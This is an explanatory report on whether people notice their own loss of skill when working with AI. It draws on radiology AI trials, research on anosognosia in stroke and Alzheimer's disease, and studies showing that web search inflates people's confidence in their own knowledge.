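# Whether people can notice their own loss of competence when they work alongside AI

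## What it takes to notice that a skill has gone

A radiologist who reads scans with an AI system every day may get good results for years while slowly becoming worse at reading scans alone. Researchers call it deskilling when a tool takes over part of a person's work and the person loses some of the ability to do that part. They studied it in airline pilots before AI users, and the concern now extends to medicine, programming and education.

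To find out whether someone has noticed losing a skill while working with AI, an investigator has to know whether the person's skill without the AI fell, whether anyone asked the person about it, and whether the person's answer was right. Research on AI often only asks people, without checking their answers. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) found 21 empirical papers on AI and noted that this literature relies overwhelmingly on self-reports. A self-report records what people believe about their own minds, and nobody can tell whether the belief is correct without also testing them.

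### Results with the AI and skill without it

Unaided skill is how well a person does a task with the AI switched off, and assisted performance is how well the person and the AI do it together. Once a hospital has adopted AI, the results it sees are nearly always assisted performance.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a trial in which Jessie Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This is reassuring for patients, but the AI group's rate would be much the same if the radiologists' own reading had become worse, provided the AI made up the difference.

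An example with invented numbers shows how much lost skill a good AI can make up for. Suppose the AI alone finds 90 of every 100 cancers, the radiologist alone finds 80, their misses are unrelated, and the radiologist accepts every correct mark the AI makes. Together they miss only the cancers both would miss, which is 10% of 20%, or 2 in 100. If the radiologist's unaided rate then falls 15 points, to 65, together they miss 10% of 35%, or 3.5 in 100, so the assisted rate drops only 1.5 points. On these assumptions, the drop in the assisted rate equals the drop in the unaided rate multiplied by the AI's miss rate, so the better the AI, the harder the loss is to notice. Real radiologists reject some correct marks, which would make the loss somewhat more visible.

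People's scores with AI can rank them differently from their scores without it. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, reports the share of cancers that radiologists found without AI and with it. Junior residents went from 56.9% to 61.6%, senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%, and consultants from 68.5% to 70.5%, a rise small enough to be chance. The senior residents were slightly behind the junior ones without AI but ahead of them with it. The differences between the two groups of residents are small and may be noise, but a manager who had only the assisted scores could not have known how the groups compared without AI.

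Losing a skill is also different from never acquiring it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) calls the second case "never-skilling", and uses "mis-skilling" for when a clinician absorbs the AI's errors into their own later reasoning. To notice a decline, an experienced radiologist can at least try to compare how they read images now with how they used to, but a trainee who learned with AI from the first day has no earlier work without it to compare with.

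*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates a mild form of never-skilling. In it, 124 adults solved logic puzzles by arranging six objects in the order that a set of clues required. They all worked alone in the first and last phases. In the 20 minutes between, some could accept a small penalty to have a simulated AI reveal the correct place of one object. People who never asked for help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute in the first phase to 3.86 in the last, while people who did ask reached 3.42. This was a shortfall in learning, not a loss of skill, because performance rose in every randomly assigned group. It rose by 1.95 objects per minute where no AI was available and by 1.32 where the penalty for help was low, though the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. People also chose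 for themselves whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may have asked more.

Wu and colleagues then used each person's pace in the middle phase to predict their pace in the last one. On average, the predictions were 0.22 objects per minute too high for people who had used the AI and 0.15 too low for the others. An outside observer who judged the AI users by their assisted work would have overrated them, but this doesn't show whether they overrated themselves.

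Automation bias is the tendency to favour the machine's answer over other evidence, including one's own judgement. As Greengrass explains, it can lead a clinician to miss a problem because no alert appeared, or to drop a correct judgement because the system advised something else. It affects radiologists too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which Chen and colleagues examined how wrong suggestions from an AI affected radiologists' accuracy and the way they searched the image. Unlike deskilling, automation bias ends when somebody removes the machine. A biased radiologist whose skill is intact will read as well as ever when the system is down, while a deskilled one will not. If either of them overlooks a tumour that the AI failed to mark, an observer can't tell from the error which problem caused it, but a test without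 the AI would show whether the skill is still there.

### Why the loss might go unnoticed

The psychologist Brooke Macnamara and colleagues set out the main hypothesis in 2024, in a paper whose title begins *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay*. They start from skill decay, the decline of a learned skill through lack of use. Decay tends to be worse in mentally demanding tasks than in mostly physical ones.

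People can stop using part of a skill while they continue to do the task. A surgeon with an AI assistant still operates, but may no longer choose the technique or identify the anatomical landmarks without prompting. Older automation also took over parts of tasks, typically by following fixed rules. AI assistants recognise patterns, estimate likely outcomes and often steer the user to a particular action, so they take over more of the thinking, which is the part of a skill most vulnerable to decay.

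Someone who gives up a task altogether knows that they have given it up. A radiologist who returns from two years in management expects to be rusty and may ask a colleague to check their first reports. A radiologist who spent the same two years reading scans with AI has no such reason for caution, because they kept reading scans and getting good results. They stopped exercising their own judgement while still doing the task, and no event marked the change. Macnamara and colleagues therefore suggest that such experts may believe their skills are still sharp when they are not.

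Macnamara and colleagues offer a theoretical perspective without data, and at the time they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Their hypothesis is that people lose skill and fail to notice, and each claim needs its own evidence. Even the first has little direct support in medicine so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. In that study, after endoscopists began using AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it.

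There is some evidence that people know only roughly how much they rely on AI, which limits how well that knowledge can warn them that a skill is going unused. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people given short, simple tasks and access to a chatbot used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who read the same tasks and said how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for 33%. On the easier versions the figures were 38% and 20%, and some people used the chatbot to add 27 and 56. Because the comparison is between two groups, it cannot show that any particular person misjudged their own use, but it suggests that someone who estimated their disuse from how often they think they rely on AI would start from too low a figure.

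In *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), including Macnamara, argue that learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, erode more readily than basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. Their main reason is that basic abilities are hard to change in either direction. People who train on a cognitive task get better at that task and at little else. They hedge this argument because schooling does seem to change basic abilities modestly, and nobody has yet followed people through decades of handing work to AI. If they are right, the loss would be narrow, and a radiologist could not treat feeling as mentally quick as ever as evidence that they can still find a small nodule unprompted. Cash and colleagues list the effect of AI on people's metacognitive skills as an open question.

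### How people judge their own skill

Metacognitive monitoring is judging the state of one's own knowledge, skill or performance. Psychologists mostly think that people cannot inspect their skills directly and instead infer how much they know from whatever cues are available. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others*, a review of how people predict their own memory, concludes that most of the evidence supports inference, though it mentions brain-imaging findings that favour direct access. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, note that on some very difficult questions, where the most common answer is wrong, people's more confident answers are less likely to be correct. This could not happen if confidence were a direct reading of knowledge.

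In ordinary life, people can infer their own skill from cues reasonably well, because the cues usually go together with skill. *Limited cue integration in metacognitive control decisions* contrasts informative cues, such as the familiarity of a word one is trying to learn, with misleading ones, such as font size. AI can make several informative cues misleading at once.

Ease is probably the most important cue people use to judge their own skill, since they are usually good at work that feels easy. But the feeling of ease can also come from the tool. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who did simple tasks with a chatbot rated the effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who did them alone, although both groups took about as long. In one of the studies in *The efficiency-gain illusion*,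 however, where people chose when to use AI, those who worked alone reported slightly less effort, perhaps because people handed over the tasks they found hard. Neither experiment had people rate their own ability, so the evidence that they go from "this was easy" to "I am good at this" comes from older research on memory and learning.

*Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes how an answer that comes to mind quickly brings a strong feeling of being right. When an AI marks a suspicious area at once, the radiologist also sees the answer quickly, but the speed comes from the AI rather than from the radiologist's own skill. Fraundorf and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt better able to retain information from web pages when the pages loaded faster, and several others in which people who looked things up came to overrate their own knowledge.

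Familiarity normally builds up with practice. A radiologist who works with AI still sees thousands of scans and discusses the same diseases in the same vocabulary, so the work stays familiar. But they no longer search an unmarked image and commit to an answer. Research on study habits suggests why this matters. In a meta-analysis that Fraundorf and colleagues report, people's predictions of what they would remember correlated 0.42 with their later scores when made right after studying, and 0.75 when made after a delay. Right after studying, the material is still active in the mind and feels secure. After a delay, people have to find out whether they can retrieve it. Seeing an answer on the screen may have a similar effect to having just read the material, and someone who always has the AI running never gets the equivalent of a delay.

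The remaining cue is results, which ought to be the best one. Doctors already get poor feedback on their errors, because a patient they misdiagnose may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die. When doctors work with AI, the results they do see reflect their assisted performance. If a radiologist reads each scan before seeing the AI's marks, every correct mark on something they missed gives them information about their unaided skill, possibly better information than they had before AI. They lose that information if the marks are visible from the start.

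People can also reason from general beliefs, such as the belief that skills fade without practice, but they often do not apply them. Fraundorf and colleagues describe experiments in which people asked to predict how much they would remember after a year gave about the same estimates as people asked about a week. Their knowledge that people forget affected the estimates only when the question used the word "forgetting". Similarly, a radiologist might agree that using AI weakens doctors' skills but not consider this when rating how well they read scans themselves.

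### Measuring the mistake

To show that someone misjudges their skill, researchers have to measure both the skill and the person's judgement of it. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a radiologist answers ten questions and is 80% confident of each answer. A well-calibrated radiologist would get eight right, so one who gets only six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

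A person can be overconfident in this way and still have good metacognitive sensitivity, which means that their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. If the same radiologist had given 90% to each of the six correct answers and 65% to each of the four wrong ones, the average would still be 80% and the overconfidence still 20 points. But every wrong answer would have a lower rating than every correct one, so the radiologist would know which cases to show to a colleague.

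Neither measure tracks change over time, so to study the loss of a skill this report uses the awareness gap, which is the actual loss of unaided skill minus the loss the person believes has occurred. If a radiologist's unaided score falls from 80 to 65 but the radiologist believes it fell to 77, the actual loss is 15 points, the believed loss is 3, and the awareness gap is 12. A positive gap means that some of the loss has gone unnoticed, and a negative gap means that the person thinks they have lost more than they have.

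A person can be well calibrated about their current skill and still have a large awareness gap, or be poorly calibrated and have no gap. For example, a radiologist might have scored 80 before using AI but expected 70, and now score 65 and expect 65. Their current self-assessment is exactly right, but they believe they have lost 5 points when they have lost 15, so their awareness gap is 10 points. Another radiologist might have scored 80 but expected 90, and now score 65 but expect 75. They were overconfident by 10 points both times, but they correctly believe they have lost 15 points, so their gap is zero.

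Measuring an awareness gap therefore requires unaided scores from both before and after people use the AI, and studies that ask people to predict their own scores do not always have both. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fraction arithmetic, some with a chatbot, and then predict how many of six problems they would solve alone. People with ordinary access to the chatbot solved 62%, against 65% for those who had practised without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other chatbot users received a message after each practice problem about how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice, which is close to the sign of disuse that Macnamara and colleagues think is missing. They asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test than chatbot users who received no messages, but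 the researchers detected no improvement in how well they predicted their scores. Nobody had taken an unaided test before practising, so the predictions concern present skill and cannot be used to calculate an awareness gap.

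## Patients who are unaware of their own deficits

On 11 June 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski told the Neurological Society of Paris about two women who were paralysed on the left side of the body and denied it. He named the condition anosognosia, and doctors now use the word for unawareness of one's own deficit after brain damage or in dementia. Viader, in *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, recounts that Gabriel Anton, a neuropsychiatrist in Graz, had already described patients in the 1890s who did not know that they were blind, deaf or paralysed, and that several of Babinski's listeners had met similar patients without formally presenting them. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that anosognosia occurs in 10–18% of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side.

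A neurologist can check such a patient's answer by looking at the arm, but this doesn't show whether the patient believes the answer. Babinski wrote that his patients did not know, or seemed not to know, that they were paralysed, and he left open whether their ignorance was real or feigned. Similarly, a radiologist who has lost skill but tells a supervisor that all is well may be unaware of the loss or unwilling to admit it. Babinski also saw patients who knew they were paralysed but treated it as trivial, which he called anosodiaphoria. A radiologist with that attitude would admit the loss if asked but might never bring it up.

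### Why a patient may not notice a paralysed arm

Most current theories start from how people control ordinary movements. When someone decides to lift an arm, the brain predicts what the movement will look and feel like and compares that prediction with what the person then sees and feels. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* explains that small mismatches help fine-tune the movement without reaching awareness, while large ones become conscious. Someone who tries to lift an arm that stays on the bed should get a very large mismatch. If the comparison fails, they get no signal that the arm has not moved, and some patients insist that they are carrying out an action while the arm lies still.

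Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in the comparison. According to *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors*, the patient may still plan the movement and predict its result, and this prediction then produces a false experience of having moved. Viader summarises a different account by Gold and colleagues, who suggested that information from the brain's motor areas never reaches the areas that process bodily sensation, so no discrepancy arises.

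The comparison also needs good feedback. In the noisy-feedback study, people became worse at detecting errors in their own movements after training with noisy visual feedback. Years of seeing only assisted results might similarly make radiologists worse at noticing their own errors, but reaching with an arm is very different from reading a scan, and nobody has tested this.

Viader also describes Levine's proposal that people feel a sensation at once but have to work out that one is missing, as in blindness or deafness. In this account, brain damage or drowsiness can disrupt that reasoning. Something similar applies to healthy people. A radiologist who overlooks a nodule isn't aware of overlooking it, and learns of the mistake only from someone or something else.

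A failed comparison explains why a patient doesn't notice that one movement has failed, but not why they go on believing that they can move. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* treats this as a problem of learning. People should combine their existing beliefs with what they perceive, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. A patient who is too sure of the old belief, or who gets too little information from the senses, will hardly change their mind. The researchers built a task in which patients had to update their beliefs about their movements, looking ahead and looking back, and confirmed in 26 people with right-hemisphere strokes that the task was sensitive to anosognosia.

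### Memory loss and an outdated self-image

Memory loss in Alzheimer's disease resembles deskilling more than paralysis does, because the ability is mental, it fades over years, and its loss is less obvious than a motionless arm. Souchay (2007), in *Metamemory in Alzheimer's Disease*, notes that Alois Alzheimer's first publication on the disease described a patient who was unaware of her condition. Souchay also notes that researchers still disagreed a century later about how unaware such patients are of their memory loss.

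The Cognitive Awareness Model divides noticing a deficit into steps. Agnew and Morris proposed it in 1998, and Morris and Mograbi reformulated it in 2013 in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease*. According to *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, the model says a person needs a store of knowledge about their own abilities, information about their current performance, a comparator that detects a mismatch between the two, and a way to update the store. Viader's article gives the example of a woman who leaves her keys behind. The comparator compares this with her stored knowledge that she does not usually do so, and she becomes aware that something unusual has happened. If it happens every week, she should eventually come to think of herself as forgetful.

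The process can break down at several points, each with its own name in the model. In executive anosognosia, the comparator fails, and the woman never recognises that forgetting her keys is unusual. In mnemonic anosognosia, she recognises it and may be annoyed with herself, but the event does not change her stored knowledge, so a week later she still describes herself as someone who never forgets her keys. In primary anosognosia, the system that makes errors conscious fails, so she has no explicit awareness of them.

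A person may still react to errors they cannot report. Viader's article includes a study in which Hainselin and colleagues examined patients with transient global amnesia, a sudden and temporary loss of memory. Of 36 patients who had not yet fully recovered, only 5 reported a memory problem spontaneously or when asked. Another 20 reported it after failing to recall a story, and 11 did not report it even then. Yet the patients were anxious and their mood was low, as though they sensed that something was wrong without knowing what.

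Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, regard mnemonic anosognosia, in which memory loss keeps patients unaware of their deficits, as the main type in Alzheimer's disease. Patients store new experiences poorly, so recent failures leave little trace, while older knowledge about themselves survives. The result is a stable but outdated picture of their own abilities, which the group called the "petrified self" in 2009. Most studies have found that patients recall the distant past better than recent years, and that general facts about their own lives can outlast memories of particular events. A retired accountant might therefore remember being good with figures but forget muddling last month's bills.

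Lenzoni and colleagues warn against taking the metaphor too literally. People with mild Alzheimer's disease can still tell their life story and reflect on how they have changed. In one line of research, they were more concerned about such changes than healthy people were.

### Psychological denial

In 1950 Weinstein and Kahn proposed that patients with anosognosia are unconsciously protecting themselves from a catastrophe. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how they tested this by asking relatives and close associates what each stroke patient had been like before the illness. They found that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope with difficulties more often than patients who knew of their paralysis. This supports the theory, but the relatives had already watched the patient deny being paralysed, which may have biased their memories.

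A patient in denial keeps a fact out of awareness because it is painful. The mechanisms described above need no such motive, and would leave a patient just as unaware of a neutral fact. A patient with a failed comparator never detects the fact, and a patient with a petrified self detects it but does not retain it.

Viader objects that denial cannot explain the many patients who are fully alert and have no history of psychological disturbance. Denial alone also does not easily explain why studies consistently link anosognosia to damage in the right hemisphere, which paralyses the left side, since a paralysed right arm must be at least as distressing. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because damage to the left hemisphere often impairs speech and makes those patients harder to question. Denial and failed monitoring can also occur together, and *The neurological implications of metacognition*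 accepts that emotional factors may make a failed comparison worse.

### Measuring unawareness

Clinicians can assess a patient's awareness of their deficits by rating it in an interview, by comparing the patient's account with that of someone who knows them well, or by comparing the patient's predicted test score with the actual score. According to *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment*, the two comparisons are the most widely used methods in Alzheimer's disease.

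The patient–informant discrepancy score is the informant's rating of the patient's problems minus the patient's own rating. Suppose a questionnaire has ten questions about everyday memory, each scored from 0 for no problem to 4 for a constant problem. A husband gives his wife 30 points out of 40 and she gives herself 12. The discrepancy is 18, which suggests that she is unaware of much of what he sees. Another woman gives herself 24 and her husband also gives her 30. She admits that her memory is poor, but her discrepancy is still 6, so by this measure she is somewhat unaware. If her husband has exaggerated because he is exhausted from looking after her, all 6 points may be his error.

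Cosentino, Metcalfe and colleagues make this criticism of discrepancy scores in *Objective Metamemory Testing Captures Awareness of Deficit in Alzheimer's Disease*, and add that a caregiver under financial and emotional strain is not an unbiased judge. The method does have an advantage when the informant knew the patient before the illness and can therefore judge change. A doctor's colleagues would be less able to judge the doctor's unaided skill, since they mostly see work done with the AI.

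Researchers can avoid relying on an informant, such as a relative, by asking patients to predict their own test scores. If a patient expects to recall eight words out of ten and recalls three, the overestimate is five words. But without a score from before the illness, the overestimate does not show that the patient is unaware of a decline. Healthy people also mispredict their scores, so researchers need a comparison group.

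A clinician can rate a patient's awareness of a deficit after only a short conversation, but must already know that the deficit exists. For this reason, Cosentino and colleagues could not use their rating scale on healthy people. The scale would be equally hard to use on a radiologist whose unaided skill nobody had tested.

### Comparing patients' awareness with their predictions

Cosentino and colleagues (2007) tested whether clinicians' ratings of patients' awareness agreed with how well the patients could predict their own memory. They recruited 24 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease and 20 healthy older people. An examiner first asked each patient about their memory, and two neuropsychologists independently rated the answers on a scale from 5 to 1. A patient who readily admitted a memory loss and connected it with dementia scored 5, one who denied it matter-of-factly scored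 2, and one who angrily insisted that nothing was wrong scored 1. The raters agreed closely. They classed 15 patients as fully or moderately aware and 9 as relatively unaware, and only one of those 9 vigorously denied any problem.

The patients then learned five obscure facts and predicted how many they would get right. Before each question they said whether they would know the answer ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), then chose from eight options. They went through the same facts four times, and the examiner never told them which answers were right.

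The researchers measured metacognitive sensitivity with a statistic called gamma. It uses every pair of questions in which a participant got one right and one wrong and rated them differently. If C is the number of pairs in which the right answer had the higher rating, and D the number in which the wrong answer did, gamma is (C − D)/(C + D). A value of 1 means the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0 means they don't separate them at all. Gamma averaged 0.76 for the aware patients, 0.69 for the healthy group and 0.28 for the unaware patients. On average, the aware patients gave the right answer the higher rating in 88% of these pairs and the unaware patients in 64%, compared with 50% for random ratings.

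When tested on their memory for the facts, the unaware patients got 8.75 answers right out of 20 on average and the aware patients 11.27, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. Poor memory alone therefore does not seem to explain why some patients judged their memory badly.

The groups also used experience differently. At the start, aware and unaware patients judged their own accuracy about equally well. Over the four rounds, the aware patients stayed accurate in their confidence, the healthy group became slightly underconfident and the unaware patients became overconfident. Before the last round, the aware patients and the healthy people predicted about as many correct answers as they had just achieved, while the unaware patients predicted one more than they had achieved, out of five. When the unaware patients did not know an answer, they were also less likely to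 say so and more likely to pick a wrong option, which may mean they did not recognise their errors as they made them.

In a similar task with the locations of designs on a grid, the unaware patients overestimated their scores by nearly two out of five. But they also remembered far fewer locations than the aware patients did, and anyone who predicts a middling score and does badly will look overconfident. The results for facts are easier to interpret because memory was similar in the two groups, but they come from just nine unaware patients. On the facts, gamma correlated 0.46 with clinicians' ratings of awareness, while overall overconfidence did not correlate reliably with those ratings.

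### Noticing an error and keeping the old belief

Mnemonic anosognosia implies that a patient can judge their memory accurately during a test and still begin the next test with the old belief. Ansell and Bucks looked for this in 18 people with Alzheimer's disease, who predicted how many words they would recall from each of three ten-word lists. Their first predictions were much too high, but they lowered them over the course of the test. After a short delay the predictions partly rose again, but not by enough for the researchers to be confident that the change was real. Lenzoni and colleagues cite a clearer result from another study, in which patients' estimates became more accurate after a test but an hour later were as inaccurate as before it.

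In *Mnemonic anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease is caused by a failure to transfer*, Silva, Pinho and colleagues followed 51 people with mild Alzheimer's disease through six weeks of memory training. They randomly assigned the patients to do memory exercises with feedback on their performance, to review pictures from a wearable camera, or to keep a diary. Before and after the training, the patients heard a list of 12 words four times and predicted each time how many they would recall.

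Before the training, patients predicted that they would recall an average of 5.1 words on their first attempt, and after it they predicted 5.9, but no group averaged more than 3.6 in either session. These opening predictions were also almost unrelated to what each patient then recalled, with a correlation of 0.04. Once patients had tried the list, their predictions followed their performance, with a correlation of 0.58 between the number of words they recalled on the first attempt and their prediction for the second. They learned from experience within the session, but six weeks of training did not make their opening predictions more accurate, even in the group that received explicit feedback.

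The opening predictions may not come from an old self-image, though. Silva and colleagues note that healthy people tend to start with about the same number, so everyone may be naming a figure that sounds reasonable, and that figure is further from the truth for someone with Alzheimer's disease. The study had no healthy comparison group to settle this. Two of the three kinds of training also improved memory, so patients had some reason to raise their predictions.

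Other patients do not seem to adjust even during the test. *Examination of the metacognitive errors that contribute to anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Cosentino, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) compared 22 aware and 27 unaware patients. The aware patients were more confident about their right answers than their wrong ones, while the unaware patients showed no clear difference. Neither judging an answer after giving it nor getting feedback from the examiner helped the unaware patients. The researchers concluded that the unaware patients' errors never reached awareness, which fits primary anosognosia better than the mnemonic kind. Some patients probably notice their errors but forget them, while others never notice them.

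### What carries over to people who use AI

No AI user has been shown to have anosognosia. The patients in these studies had a stroke, dementia or another disorder of memory, but an AI user can misjudge their skill without having any of these. Calling such a person anosognosic would wrongly suggest that they cannot learn the truth, when they may never have seen how they perform without AI. The comparison with patients is a useful source of hypotheses and methods.

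The most promising hypothesis is that a radiologist's view of their own skill may date from before they used AI. In terms of the Cognitive Awareness Model, such a radiologist has an intact comparator and intact memory for their own failures, but lacks information about how they now perform without AI, so nothing contradicts the old view.

Healthy people can correct themselves when they get the information. The healthy group in the 2007 study adjusted their predictions to their earlier scores, although nobody told them those scores. Silva and colleagues also cite a study by Buckley and colleagues, who followed 535 people without dementia and 152 with dementia for about three years. Among the people without dementia, ratings of how much they had changed correlated with how much they had actually changed. Among those with Alzheimer's disease, people who performed worse rated themselves better.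 The people without dementia may still have underestimated their decline, because a correlation shows only that those who declined more also reported more decline. It would be the same if everyone had underestimated their loss by ten points.

The kind of information may matter too. A score from an unaided test is more direct evidence of skill than the messages about handed-over work that Maier and colleagues gave to chatbot users, and it could also help to separate the possible causes of a wrong self-assessment. An investigator could ask radiologists to rate their unaided skill before such a test, on seeing the result, and again some weeks later. If they had only lacked information, their ratings should move towards the test result and stay there. If the ratings later drifted back, the problem would be closer to the failure of updating in Alzheimer's disease, though in healthy people the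 cause might be ordinary forgetting or a wish to think well of themselves.

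## Search engines and the feeling of knowing

People who cannot remember an answer often still have a sense of whether they could recognise it or retrieve it later. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. In healthy people it is usually fairly accurate. But someone with a search engine can see the answer before they have finished trying to remember it, and then they never find out whether the feeling was right.

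### Testing the feeling

In *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, Hart (1965) introduced a recall-judgement-recognition test. People first try to answer a question from memory. If they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer, then choose from several options. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) give the example of a question about the planets, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options. In Hart's two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, participants could predict fairly well which of the forgotten answers they would recognise.

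The psychologist Asher Koriat (1995) notes that many researchers have since replicated this result, mostly with recognition tests. Nelson and colleagues found that the feeling of knowing also predicts how well people relearn a forgotten answer. When people had no answer to offer, those with a stronger feeling of knowing searched their memory for longer before giving up, but this link disappeared or reversed when they had offered a wrong answer.

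Researchers usually score these judgements with the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, as the HED Task Catalog's *Feeling-of-Knowing Task* explains. This is the statistic that Cosentino and colleagues used with Alzheimer's patients. Suppose someone fails to recall the answers to five questions, rates their feeling of knowing for each from 1 to 5, and then takes the recognition test:

| Question | Feeling of knowing | Recognised the answer? |
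|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes |
| B | 4 | Yes |
| C | 4 | No |
| D | 2 | Yes |
| E | 1 | No |

Pairing each of the three recognised answers with each of the two unrecognised ones gives six pairs. In four of them (A–C, A–E, B–E and D–E) the recognised answer had the higher rating, and in one (D–C) it had the lower. B and C are tied, and gamma leaves ties out. So gamma is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.6, which means the person's ratings are informative but far from perfect. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because D may have been a lucky guess, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

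Gamma depends only on the order of the ratings. If the same person's confidence rose by the same amount on every question, gamma would still be 0.6. The search-engine experiments are about overall confidence, so a good gamma would not rule out the problem seen in those experiments.

### Where the feeling comes from

The feeling of knowing, like other judgements people make about their own knowledge, seems to be an inference from cues. Researchers have proposed two main cues.

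The feeling of knowing depends partly on how familiar the question seems. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter tested this in 1992 by showing people arithmetic problems and asking them to decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer or would have to calculate it. People more often thought they knew the answer when they had already seen parts of the problem, such as its two numbers, even if those parts appeared in a new combination whose answer they had never seen.

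The other cue is how much information comes to mind when people try to retrieve the answer. In *How do we know that we know?*, Koriat (1993) argued that people rely on this cue whether or not the information is correct. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may think of Sydney, its harbour and its opera house, and feel close to the answer even though these details are all about the wrong city. The feeling is still right most of the time, because what people recall about something they have learned is mostly correct. In *The Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (2000) adds that people make this inference without intending to or noticing it. They notice only the feeling, so they cannot easily check what produced it.

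The two accounts are compatible, and both may apply to someone who watches a tool solve many problems. A programmer who has seen a chatbot repair a hundred database errors will find the next one familiar, and thinking about it will bring to mind function names and fragments of earlier repairs. By either account, they should feel that they know how to fix it, even though they may never have worked out a repair themselves or may have lost some of their ability to do so. This is only a prediction. Reder and Ritter studied whether people thought they knew the answer to a sum, which is much simpler than judging whether one can still do a job.

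### What searching does to people's view of themselves

Adrian Ward's doctoral dissertation, *One with the Cloud* (2013), connected the feeling of knowing to web search. A search is often quicker than trying to remember, so people look up things they believe they know but cannot recall at the moment. When the answer appears, they recognise it, and this seems to confirm that they knew it all along, even though they may well have been unable to produce it. Someone who asks a friend or goes to a library is clearly reminded that the knowledge came from elsewhere, but a search engine is so quick and unobtrusive that people may miss this.

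Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, tested whether searching changes how people rate themselves on topics they have not searched for. In their first experiment, as described in Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, about 200 Americans considered four questions, and the researchers told half of them to search for the answers. Those who had searched then rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated topics. Flanagin and Lew (2023) give the example of people who looked up the phases of the moon and then thought they could answer more about American history. They had learned nothing about American history from the search, so their higher ratings can't reflect new knowledge.

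Fisher and colleagues ran eight further experiments to test other explanations. The effect remained when both groups spent the same time and saw the same content. People who had searched also expected their brains to be more active while they answered the unrelated questions, which suggests that they were rating their own knowledge and not what they could look up. According to PsyPost's *Searching the Internet inflates estimates of internal knowledge* (2015), the effect appeared even when the search turned up no answer. It shrank or disappeared when the researchers supplied a link, or when they asked about people's own lives. These results suggest that the effect comes from the act of searching rather than from what people read. But a difference in ratings does not show which group rated its knowledge more accurately.

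Ward addressed that in 2021 in eight experiments, which Sanchez (2022) describes in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*. In the first, people answered ten general-knowledge questions either alone or with Google, then completed a scale of cognitive self-esteem, which measures how highly people rate their own thinking, memory and ability to find information. The Google users answered more questions correctly, but they also rated their own memory higher. In the third experiment, everyone saw the correct answers to the first quiz and then predicted their score on a second quiz, taken without Google. Those who had used Google predicted higher scores than the others but scored no higher.

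Three of Ward's other experiments show how strong the effect is and how easily it goes away. In one, Ward falsely told some people who had worked without Google that they had got eight answers out of ten right. Those who believed it became about as confident in their memory as the Google users. In another, Ward delayed Google's results by 25 seconds, which gave people time to search their own memory first. They rated themselves no higher than people who had worked without Google. In the third, people wrote down their own answer before searching, which also lowered their confidence and their predictions.

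In the last experiment, people answered 50 questions either from memory, with Google, or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. Ward then showed them those questions mixed with 20 new ones and asked whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and more often attributed answers they had found online to their own knowledge. Wikipedia users had to read through a page to find the answer, which probably helped them remember where it came from.

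The difference between Ward's groups may come partly from the people who worked alone. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which a hard general-knowledge test led people to lower their estimates of their own knowledge, intelligence and memory. People who answer hard questions without Google may likewise discover how much they don't know. This would explain why Ward found no effect of Google on self-ratings when the questions were easy, since people working alone rarely failed those. It would also explain why writing an answer first helped. If so, Google mainly spared people failures that would have lowered their confidence, rather than inflating it. Working with AI every day may spare people similar failures.

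Later work has mostly found the same rise in self-ratings. In *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem*, Akgun and Toker (2025) found that 164 undergraduates rated themselves higher when they had access to search tools than when they didn't. Students who started with lower ratings rose more. That may be a real difference between people, but chance would also produce it, since people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to the average the next time. The scale also covers finding information, which people really do better with a search engine, so part of the rise may be accurate.

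### Why searching raises confidence, and when it doesn't

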